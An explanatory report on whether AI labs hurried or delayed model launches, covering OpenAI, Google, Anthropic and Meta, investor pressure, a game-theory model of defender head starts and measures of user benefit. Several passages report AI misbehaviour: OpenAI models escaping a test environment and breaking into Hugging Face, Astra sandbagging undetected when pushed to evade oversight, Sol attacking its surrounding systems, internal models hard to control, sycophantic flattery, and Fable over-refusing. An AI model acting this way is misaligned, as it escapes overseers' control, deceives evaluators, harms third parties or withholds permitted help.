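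OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. At the end of 2025 the families' cases were still awaiting trial, and no court had made a finding about the launch date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted a new suit that December over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking".

Even if the families prove that OpenAI hurried the launch, they would still have to connect the hurry to the harm. The tests in May 2024 covered whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks, persuade people, or act without human control. The lawsuits mostly concern long personal conversations. Many of these took place months later, after OpenAI had updated the model and users had begun to complain that it flattered them too much. Another month of the same tests might have missed the problem.

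Google's conference is enough to explain the date of OpenAI's May 2024 launch. OpenAI closed a large funding round five months later, in October, but none of the reported accounts mentions investors asking for a launch in May.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. On April 4 he reversed this and promised o3 within a couple of weeks, and OpenAI released it on April 16.

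Five days before the launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests, citing eight people who worked for OpenAI or for outside groups that tested its models. According to the summary in TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they had "just days" for tests that would normally take several months, and some had less than a week with o3. For GPT-4, released in 2023, testers had six months and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless".

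Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and some worked outside the company, so they were less likely to be repeating the same office rumour. The testers knew first-hand how long they had been given, but they were less well placed to know why, since they may not have been involved in setting the deadline. According to TechBriefly, OpenAI was hurrying to stay ahead of rivals, especially makers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek.

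OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the work faster. But automation can't explain cutting several months from work that depends on people finding new ways to misuse a model. Two months of testing GPT-4 revealed abilities that a few days of testing would have missed.

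The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change a little, because OpenAI released few models at the time and six months was unusually long even then. Testers also complained that they sometimes examined a less advanced version than the one the public received. OpenAI answered that the versions were nearly the same.

After the launch, METR also said that it had only a short time to test o3. OpenAI's system card showed that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions in a test about real people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. The company found this fault before the launch and released the model anyway, so longer testing would not have changed that decision. No public evidence shows that o3 caused a disaster that more testing would have prevented, which is reassuring about this model but could also be the result of luck.

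Altman explained the change of plan in April more simply, saying that combining everything into GPT-5 had been harder than expected. Releasing o3 separately filled the gap. OpenAI had already announced SoftBank's commitment on March 31, and the condition attached to it concerned the company's legal structure, so launching o3 in April would not have helped secure the money.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red" memo

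GPT-5.2 has the best-documented schedule of the four, and the most direct dispute about it.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 12 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| December 1 | Altman declares a "code red" in a memo to staff |
| December 5 | The Verge reports that GPT-5.2 will launch on December 9 |
| December 9 | The Wall Street Journal's report that executives overruled staff is in circulation |
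| December 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

OpenAI took 97 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and only 29 to get from there to GPT-5.2.

The technology news site The Information was the first to obtain details of the memo. Altman wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and told staff to concentrate on improving it. *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) drew on Bloomberg's own sources to report the memo and its call for a "surge", so there is little doubt that the memo existed or that it was about rivals. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI had previously declared code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

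Altman had reasons to worry. Kahn and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with over 800 million users a week. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated OpenAI's share of the business market at 27%, compared with 40% for Anthropic and 21% for Google. OpenAI disputed these figures and pointed out that Menlo invests in Anthropic.

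The claim that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-5.2 comes from Tom Warren of The Verge. People familiar with the company's plans told him that it had intended to launch the model later in December but moved the date because of competition. 9to5Mac repeated his report that the new date was December 9. OpenAI released the model two days after that, close enough to suggest that his sources knew the plan. If the original date was in December, the launch moved by less than three weeks.

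The Wall Street Journal then reported a disagreement inside OpenAI. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described the memo as a choice to put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of long-term research. People familiar with the matter said that some employees had asked for a later launch so that the company could improve the model, according to the fuller text of the report reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Executives overruled them, hoping that GPT-5.2 would bring new momentum, particularly with programmers and businesses.

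This may have been less serious than it sounds. The Journal's reporters did not say how many employees wanted more time, what their jobs were or how much more time they wanted. Training has no natural end, so some researchers at any lab would probably like another few weeks before any launch. The employees reportedly wanted to improve the model's quality, and nobody in the story said that OpenAI had left a safety test unfinished.

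### What Simo denied

Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products, responded to the reports on launch day. Kahn reported that she told journalists the code red had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been working on the model for many months and does not develop models in a week. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that the company's executives also denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3.

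Simo's denial and Warren's report could both be true. According to Goldman, Altman had already promised a new model for the following week in his December 1 memo. OpenAI must therefore have chosen the approximate date by the time he declared the code red, so Simo could truthfully say that the code red was not the reason for it. But Google had released Gemini 3 thirteen days before the memo. OpenAI could have brought the launch forward in late November, in which case the same worry about Google led to both the new date and the memo.

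The executives' denial about Gemini 3 is harder to reconcile with Warren's sources. Their reason was that OpenAI had spent many months on GPT-5.2 and develops several models at once. This is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in a panic, but Warren's sources were talking about the launch date, which a company can bring forward by two weeks even after spending a year on a model.

OpenAI's best evidence is its executives' statement that companies including Zoom, Shopify and the legal AI firm Harvey had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks. Kahn concluded that OpenAI must have finished the model before the memo. If so, the product had been tested even though its launch date was hurried. Simo added that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures, and that GPT-5.2 did better than earlier models on tests about self-harm and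 emotional reliance. OpenAI ran and described these tests itself.

Simo also had an interest in the answer, because admitting that executives had rushed a model would have looked bad on the day they were selling it. According to Low's reprint, she was one of the executives who had pushed for more resources for ChatGPT. She has since left OpenAI, eWeek reported in *OpenAI's Reset*. The unnamed employees had an interest too, since they had just lost an argument. There is no internal schedule from November to settle the date, but Warren's account seems more likely than not, mainly because he predicted the launch so closely.

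### How GPT-5.2 turned out

Although employees had still wanted to fix things in GPT-5.2, the model did well in tests after its release. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected independent results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 73 on an index of ten tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, while GPT-5.1 scored 70. GPT-5.2 also solved 52.9% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1.

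*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review written soon after the launch, praised the model's ability to follow instructions but said that people strongly disliked its personality. It recommended Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for most tasks other than programming. OpenAI's executives may have expected this criticism, since they had already planned a faster model with a better personality for January, after which Altman intended to end the code red.

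A lab that updates its models every few weeks loses little by launching an imperfect one, as long as the faults only annoy users. This weakens the case that executives should have waited, even if the January plan proves that the product was unfinished.

### Were investors part of it?

OpenAI needed a lot of money in December 2025. Goldman wrote that the company was counting on raising another $100 billion and had to keep its subscription revenue growing to satisfy investors. It had also signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure. The Journal's reporters thought that if rivals kept gaining ground, OpenAI might be unable to pay for these contracts and could even struggle to survive. Amazon agreed to its conditional investment two months after the launch.

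Altman's instructions don't look much like an attempt to impress investors quickly, though. Kahn and colleagues reported that he postponed some work on AI agents, as well as advertising and online shopping, two of the main products that were supposed to bring in revenue. If he had wanted better sales figures for the next funding round, he would more likely have hurried the advertising. He might still have thought that investors cared more about being ahead of Google than about sales. In the memo he said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, which ranks models by having people compare answers from two of them and vote for the better one. The ranking is public, so investors can see it as well as customers.

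A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that the two kinds of pressure are connected. If Google's models became better, the researcher said, OpenAI would lose the developers who pay to build on its models, and Google might then give Gemini away and destroy OpenAI's subscription business as well. Altman could have recognized this risk without hearing about it from an investor.

### Sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman

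Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for abandoning its charitable purpose. Sworn accounts of how OpenAI approved releases became public in pretrial filings and at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The accounts concern events in 2022 and 2023, before any of the three OpenAI launches above.

The most detailed account came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported her recorded testimony. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Murati asked Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. When asked in her testimony whether Altman had told her the truth, she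 said no. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

Former board member Tasha McCauley identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo in a sworn deposition. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts from her testimony. McCauley agreed that the GPT-4 Turbo incident was one of the reasons the board fired Altman in November 2023. The reasons also included his claim that the safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4 and his failure to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India.

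According to Murati, somebody tried to skip a check and she prevented it. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's evidence is stronger because she was there and said she sent the model to the board herself, whereas Molo was stating what he hoped to prove.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that Microsoft offered a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had assessed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that she didn't consider the model a huge risk, but thought OpenAI needed reliable habits before its models became more dangerous. She also conceded, as a guess, that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

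Several witnesses also said that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling its board. Helen Toner, then a director, learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Another director, Shivon Zilis, said that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). These accounts show that the directors had no chance to question the date, but not that OpenAI had planned a later one or skipped a test.

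### How the testimony compares with anonymous accounts

Sworn witnesses give their names, answer hostile questions and can be prosecuted if they lie. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows the value of those questions most clearly. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying, with screenshots as evidence. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, Sutskever didn't know. He had not spoken to Kwon about it, and all the screenshots in that part of the memo had come from Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

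A newspaper story that relies on "three people familiar with the matter" could have the same weakness. If two of them got their information from the third, the reporter has only one source, and readers can't tell. Good reporters try to check this, but nobody cross-examines the sources in public.

The witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Musk's lawyers also chose which exhibits to file, and GeekWire described one batch as a partial record selected to support his claims.

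The court didn't decide whose account of the releases was right, so no judge or jury has confirmed the testimony. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he planned to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

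The anonymous accounts are in one respect more useful for explaining launch dates. Their sources spoke within days or months of the launch and talked about deadlines. The trial witnesses were recalling events from about three years earlier, and lawyers had asked them mainly about Altman's honesty. Their testimony is better evidence of whether a particular review took place than of why a model came out on a particular day.

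### Rivals, investors and the missing cases

The table sorts the four launches, together with the release in India, by what the evidence supports.

| Case | Did the date move? | What was reportedly cut short or left out | Pressure that the sources describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | No earlier plan is public | Work on faults that staff had reported | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| GPT-4o | Only according to the lawsuits | Safety tests, done in about a week | Google's conference |
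| o3 | OpenAI publicly changed its plan | Safety tests, reduced to days | Rivals, especially DeepSeek |
| GPT-5.2 | Probably, by less than three weeks | Extra time to improve quality | Google |
| GPT-4 in India | Unknown | Review by the safety board | None stated |

All four main cases involve rivals, but no source describes an investor asking for an earlier date in any of them. The India case comes closest, because Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor. But Microsoft was also a partner with a search engine to improve, and Campbell did not say that Microsoft acted to protect its investment.

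The lawsuit produced one direct claim about investor pressure. In a filing that Heath quoted, Musk's lawyers alleged that Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI must generate $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion of investment. OpenAI then expanded the team that brought products to market. The two companies began negotiating the investment in the summer of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. If the allegation is true, OpenAI changed its behaviour to meet a revenue target set by an investor.

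Such a target would push a lab to sell more, and probably sooner, but the filing doesn't connect it to a particular launch date. ChatGPT was free at first, so launching it was an unlikely way to reach a revenue target. According to the same filing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, didn't urge Altman to add a paid version until ChatGPT had become a hit. The allegation also comes from one side in a lawsuit that failed.

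A text message from 2022 shows OpenAI under pressure from a rival. Its leaders had heard that the start-up Stability AI was about to give away a model similar to OpenAI's, and Murati objected to the idea of getting theirs out "in a couple of weeks at any cost". Heath's extract doesn't show whether OpenAI went ahead. But Murati was writing to colleagues at the time, with no journalist or court in mind, so the message is better evidence of motive than most later statements.

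Rivals may appear more often in these stories partly because their influence is easier to see. When Google launches a model, every OpenAI employee knows about it and can connect it to a new deadline. A conversation with an investor usually involves the chief executive, the finance chief and perhaps a few directors, who have little reason to tell a reporter. Suppose rivals hurried ten launches and investors hurried another ten. If employees leak the reason for half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the public will hear of five launches hurried by rivals and one by investors.

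Employees who wanted more time and were overruled are also more likely to leak than those who thought the schedule was reasonable. Journalists have more reason to publish if the launch goes badly or the company is famous. Three of the four main cases come from OpenAI, which could mean that it hurries more than its rivals, or only that more of its staff talk to reporters.

Some evidence of haste doesn't depend on leaks. For example, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after it released the model. Dated documents like this exist for every lab, including those whose employees never speak to the press. They can show that a model came out before its paperwork, but not who wanted that.

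## Launches that were delayed or restricted

Companies tend to announce cautious delays themselves, whereas hurried launches usually become public through leaks. Much of the evidence about delays therefore comes from people who want the delay to look responsible, which biases it in the opposite direction from the evidence about hurried launches.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision mainly to the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in software, including major operating systems and web browsers. The same ability could help defenders repair flaws or attackers exploit them.

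*Project Glasswing* describes a programme through which Anthropic gave a small group access to the model for cybersecurity work only. The group included 11 outside launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest shareholders, were also launch partners, but Anthropic would have had reason to include them anyway because they run so much of the world's computing.

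Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The company first reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, which it had never done before internal use. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and according to a footnote in the system card, its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic restricted the release anyway, which meant that no written rule set out when the restriction should end.

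Wider access came nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for the organisations that already had access. Three days later, a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models temporarily. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". When a request touched a high-risk area, Anthropic blocked Fable's answer and in most cases had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, reply instead.

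### Danger, chips or publicity

Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify some restriction. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from outside Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

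Sceptics suspected that Anthropic held the model back because it lacked the chips to serve it to everyone. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, quoted Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, who shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought "there is also a resource limitation at play". Early estimates put the price at about five times that of Opus, which suggests the model was expensive to run. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote in May that the accusation had grown louder as Anthropic's services became unreliable and outside analysts questioned how big an advance Mythos was. Anthropic said safety was its only motive.

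Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million in free use doesn't rule out a shortage of chips, because that amount was little more than a day's revenue at the $30 billion annual run rate Nolan reported.

A shortage of chips can explain why only about 50 organisations got the model in April, but not why Anthropic kept its hacking skills from most users after opening access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a single model in two configurations, one for general use and one with fewer safeguards. By then Anthropic was serving the model to everyone, so the restriction did not obviously save computing power. The company was also still buying expensive capacity at short notice in the third quarter, after the wider launch. Scarce capacity may have lengthened the wait, but it was probably not the only reason for it.

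Withholding the model was also good publicity. Paulo Shakarian, an AI professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Anthropic's approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who influence large contracts. Nolan put Anthropic's valuation at around $380 billion in April. By late May, before the public could use any model of this class, investors had valued the company at $965 billion.

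That rise shows that a lab can withhold its best model and still attract investors, but withholding the model may have contributed little to the rise. Anthropic's revenue run rate had already risen 58% in March. The company also didn't choose when the publicity began, because Fortune had found blog posts about Mythos in an unsecured data store a few weeks before the announcement. No document or insider account shows that Anthropic withheld the model to help its IPO.

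Caution also had a commercial cost. In September, Axios reported that Anthropic had designed its updated models to address complaints about the first Fable, including that it refused requests too readily. More customers might have liked a model that refused less, even if it was more dangerous.

### What OpenAI paused on Astra

OpenAI's delay to GPT-6 Astra is easy to misdate because the company stopped several kinds of work and announced the stoppages at different times. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to learn of the incident. Astra was not involved, but the incident exposed weaknesses in the systems where OpenAI trained and tested all its models.

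| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
| August 7 | It announces that Astra may have critical hacking abilities and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | It discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
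| August 28 | It restarts the large run, which is for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | It confirms that Astra has reached the critical level |
| September 3 | It releases Astra to a first group of organisations |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that follows pretraining. The pause came before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), although some news coverage made it sound as if the pause was just starting. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from one another, and to expand its monitoring of models.

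Astra's test results gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Work that met the new security rules could continue, so OpenAI never stopped developing Astra altogether.

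Astra could still come out on September 3, only six days after the large training run restarted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the run was for later versions. The framework also allowed OpenAI to release a critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and the company judged that they did. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol tried to 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

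Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests in the first test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than Sol and could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade oversight. OpenAI launched it anyway, but added extra monitoring and limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying users would get the restricted version "in the coming days".

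There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI delayed Astra's launch. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks". In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay. Nobody has published the original date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

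OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

Some of this cost was unavoidable, since OpenAI could hardly keep running models in systems that had just failed. It also had a staffing reason to pause. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the short testing period for o3.

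Rivals may have influenced when the delay ended. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced model updates in the same week as Astra's launch. Freedman said the length of such pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for labs to verify that their models behave as intended. However, no source has reported that executives cut the Astra work short, and OpenAI ruled out a 2026 IPO nine days later.

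### Delays for quality or more tests

In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model. In June, Sam Altman moved it to later in the summer, saying that researchers had achieved something unexpected. On July 11 he postponed it again for more safety tests and pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the model back once it was public. OpenAI released it as gpt-oss on August 5.

Altman's reason makes sense, but the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day of the second postponement, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own model. No public evidence shows whether it did.

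Meta delayed two models because of concerns about their quality. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had delayed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta's shares fell by about 2% that day. The company never released the model. In March 2026, The New York Times reported a delay to a second model, code-named Avocado, which had done worse than rivals' models in internal tests.

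Investors have reason to treat a delay for quality differently from a delay for safety, because the first suggests that the model is weak and the second can suggest that it is unusually strong. Alphabet's shares fell after reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late and weaker than hoped, while Anthropic's valuation more than doubled during the period when it was withholding Mythos.

These are too few cases to establish a pattern, and Anthropic's revenue was growing unusually fast. Investors also disagreed about safety warnings. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cited a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another investor called the company's warnings credible. But if investors forgive delays more easily when the reason is safety, a lab with a weak model has a reason to say it needs more safety tests. Outsiders can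 check such a claim against what the lab does during the delay. Anthropic kept the hacking restrictions after the wider launch, and OpenAI described specific changes to its systems, which makes their explanations more believable than a statement about safety without such details.

### Why a head start for defenders can help

In a July 2026 paper, Landolt and colleagues asked when a lab should give a powerful hacking model to defenders before everyone else. They modeled the decision as a game between a lab, a defender who repairs software and an attacker who exploits it. The lab moves first by choosing how many weeks, W, the attacker must wait for the new model. The defender gets it immediately. If W is zero, the launch is public. The lab can also impose an embargo, so that both sides keep using the previous model.

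Each side then attempts one step a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. A better model makes each step more likely to succeed. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the expected time for a whole sequence is

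1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + … + 1/κₙ

Nobody has measured these probabilities. Landolt and colleagues estimated them using a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, that reviewed published test results. With Mythos Preview, the panel's average estimates for the defender were 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the patch always takes one week. The average estimates for the attacker were 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit. The previous model is Opus 4.6.

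| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (embargo) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides (public launch) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

These averages are for a single flaw and assume that the head start lasts long enough. Unlike the full game, they also leave out the attacker's option of studying a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. But they show why a public launch can be worse than an embargo. Mythos Preview speeds up the attacker more than the defender, who was already slower, so the defender finishes first only with a head start.

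The full game gives a similar result. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changes the defender's losses. With two flaws to repair, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the attack frequency to 0.27. With one flaw, the typical best head start is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the panel's estimates at random, and some head start was still best in 95% of the one-flaw trials.

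Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for 63 days before Fable 5 came out, which is shorter than either figure. But the comparison is loose, because Fable 5 was released with safeguards against hacking, an option the game doesn't include. If the safeguards worked, attackers didn't get the new abilities in June, and the defenders' advantage continued.

The answer also depends on how much the lab loses by waiting, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume. They count one week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw as 1 unit of damage, and set the lab's loss from delay at 0.05 units a week. With a 24-week head start, the lab loses 1.2 units and the defender avoids 3.48 units of damage compared with a public launch. If the lab lost more than about 0.145 units a week, it would do better to launch publicly than to wait 24 weeks, though a shorter head start might still be worthwhile.

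In the game, investor pressure would raise that weekly cost. A lab that expects to lose customers or funding while it waits will choose a shorter head start. The game may also overstate labs' patience, because it assumes that the lab values the defender's losses as highly as its own. It also leaves out rival labs, and a head start loses much of its value once a competitor sells a similar model to everyone.

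### Keeping the strongest models inside

A lab can also decide never to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that seemed more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell, so it may not have been a cancelled launch.

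For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that by November, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders only products built with them.

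Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Many of these employees own valuable shares, so a warning that could slow sales goes against their financial interest, which makes it more credible. But calling a product "too powerful to release" also flatters it. Mills's sources did not describe a model that executives had decided to launch over their objections, so the report is evidence that employees feared future decisions, not that a launch was hurried.

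OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed that withholding a model solves the problem, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The events of 2026 support that objection. OpenAI was testing the models internally when they broke into Hugging Face, and one of them was unreleased. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner had access, and the company said this use had revealed problems in its safety processes. Restricting a model to employees keeps it from criminals but does little to stop the model from acting outside its instructions when it has access to the company's systems.

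Keeping a model for internal use could also weaken the link between investors and launch dates without slowing the race, since a lab can still use its best model to develop the next one. Customers could not notice faults, and outside researchers could study the model only with the lab's permission. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Someone tracking only launch dates would not have noticed such an early delay.

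## What user data can and cannot say about readiness

A lab that launches a model early can argue that it is putting users first, because they get something better sooner. Whether that is true depends on what the lab means by putting users first. It may mean giving people what they click on and come back to, what they say they like, or what is good for them.

### Three ways to measure success with users

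| Meaning | How a lab measures it | How soon it gets results | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users return to | Records of daily, weekly and monthly visits, and subscriptions | Days or weeks | Why people come back |
| What users say they like | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and choices between two answers | Seconds | People who don't vote, and effects that come later |
| What does users good | Surveys, experiments with a comparison group, and experts' reviews of conversations | Weeks or months | Rare harms, because samples are usually small |

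OpenAI told users in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that "our goals are aligned with yours". It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It also tracked how often they returned, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a fair sign of usefulness for a tool that checks spreadsheets, but they can also reflect compulsive use.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured all three meanings in the same experiment. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI model. Some participants got a model that endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved. Those with the endorsing model rated its answers 9% higher and their own likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. They also felt 25% more strongly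 that they were in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Nobody could check who was at fault in these conflicts, so some of the flattered participants may have been right. But the effects on judgment were larger in two further experiments with invented dilemmas, where an online community had agreed that the person was in the wrong. The lack of a neutral model for comparison is a more serious limitation, because part of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking criticism. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but did not track whether they did.

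Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. The researchers used an AI classifier to find conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, or in which users let the model make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

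Ratings were well below average in conversations where users had acted on the model's advice and often regretted it, such as by sending a message it had written. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A thumbs-down therefore helps detect only the harms that users notice. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, severe cases of the most common risk, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

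Frequent visits are no better as a sign of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). MIT Media Lab cautioned that this was a correlation. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

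### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

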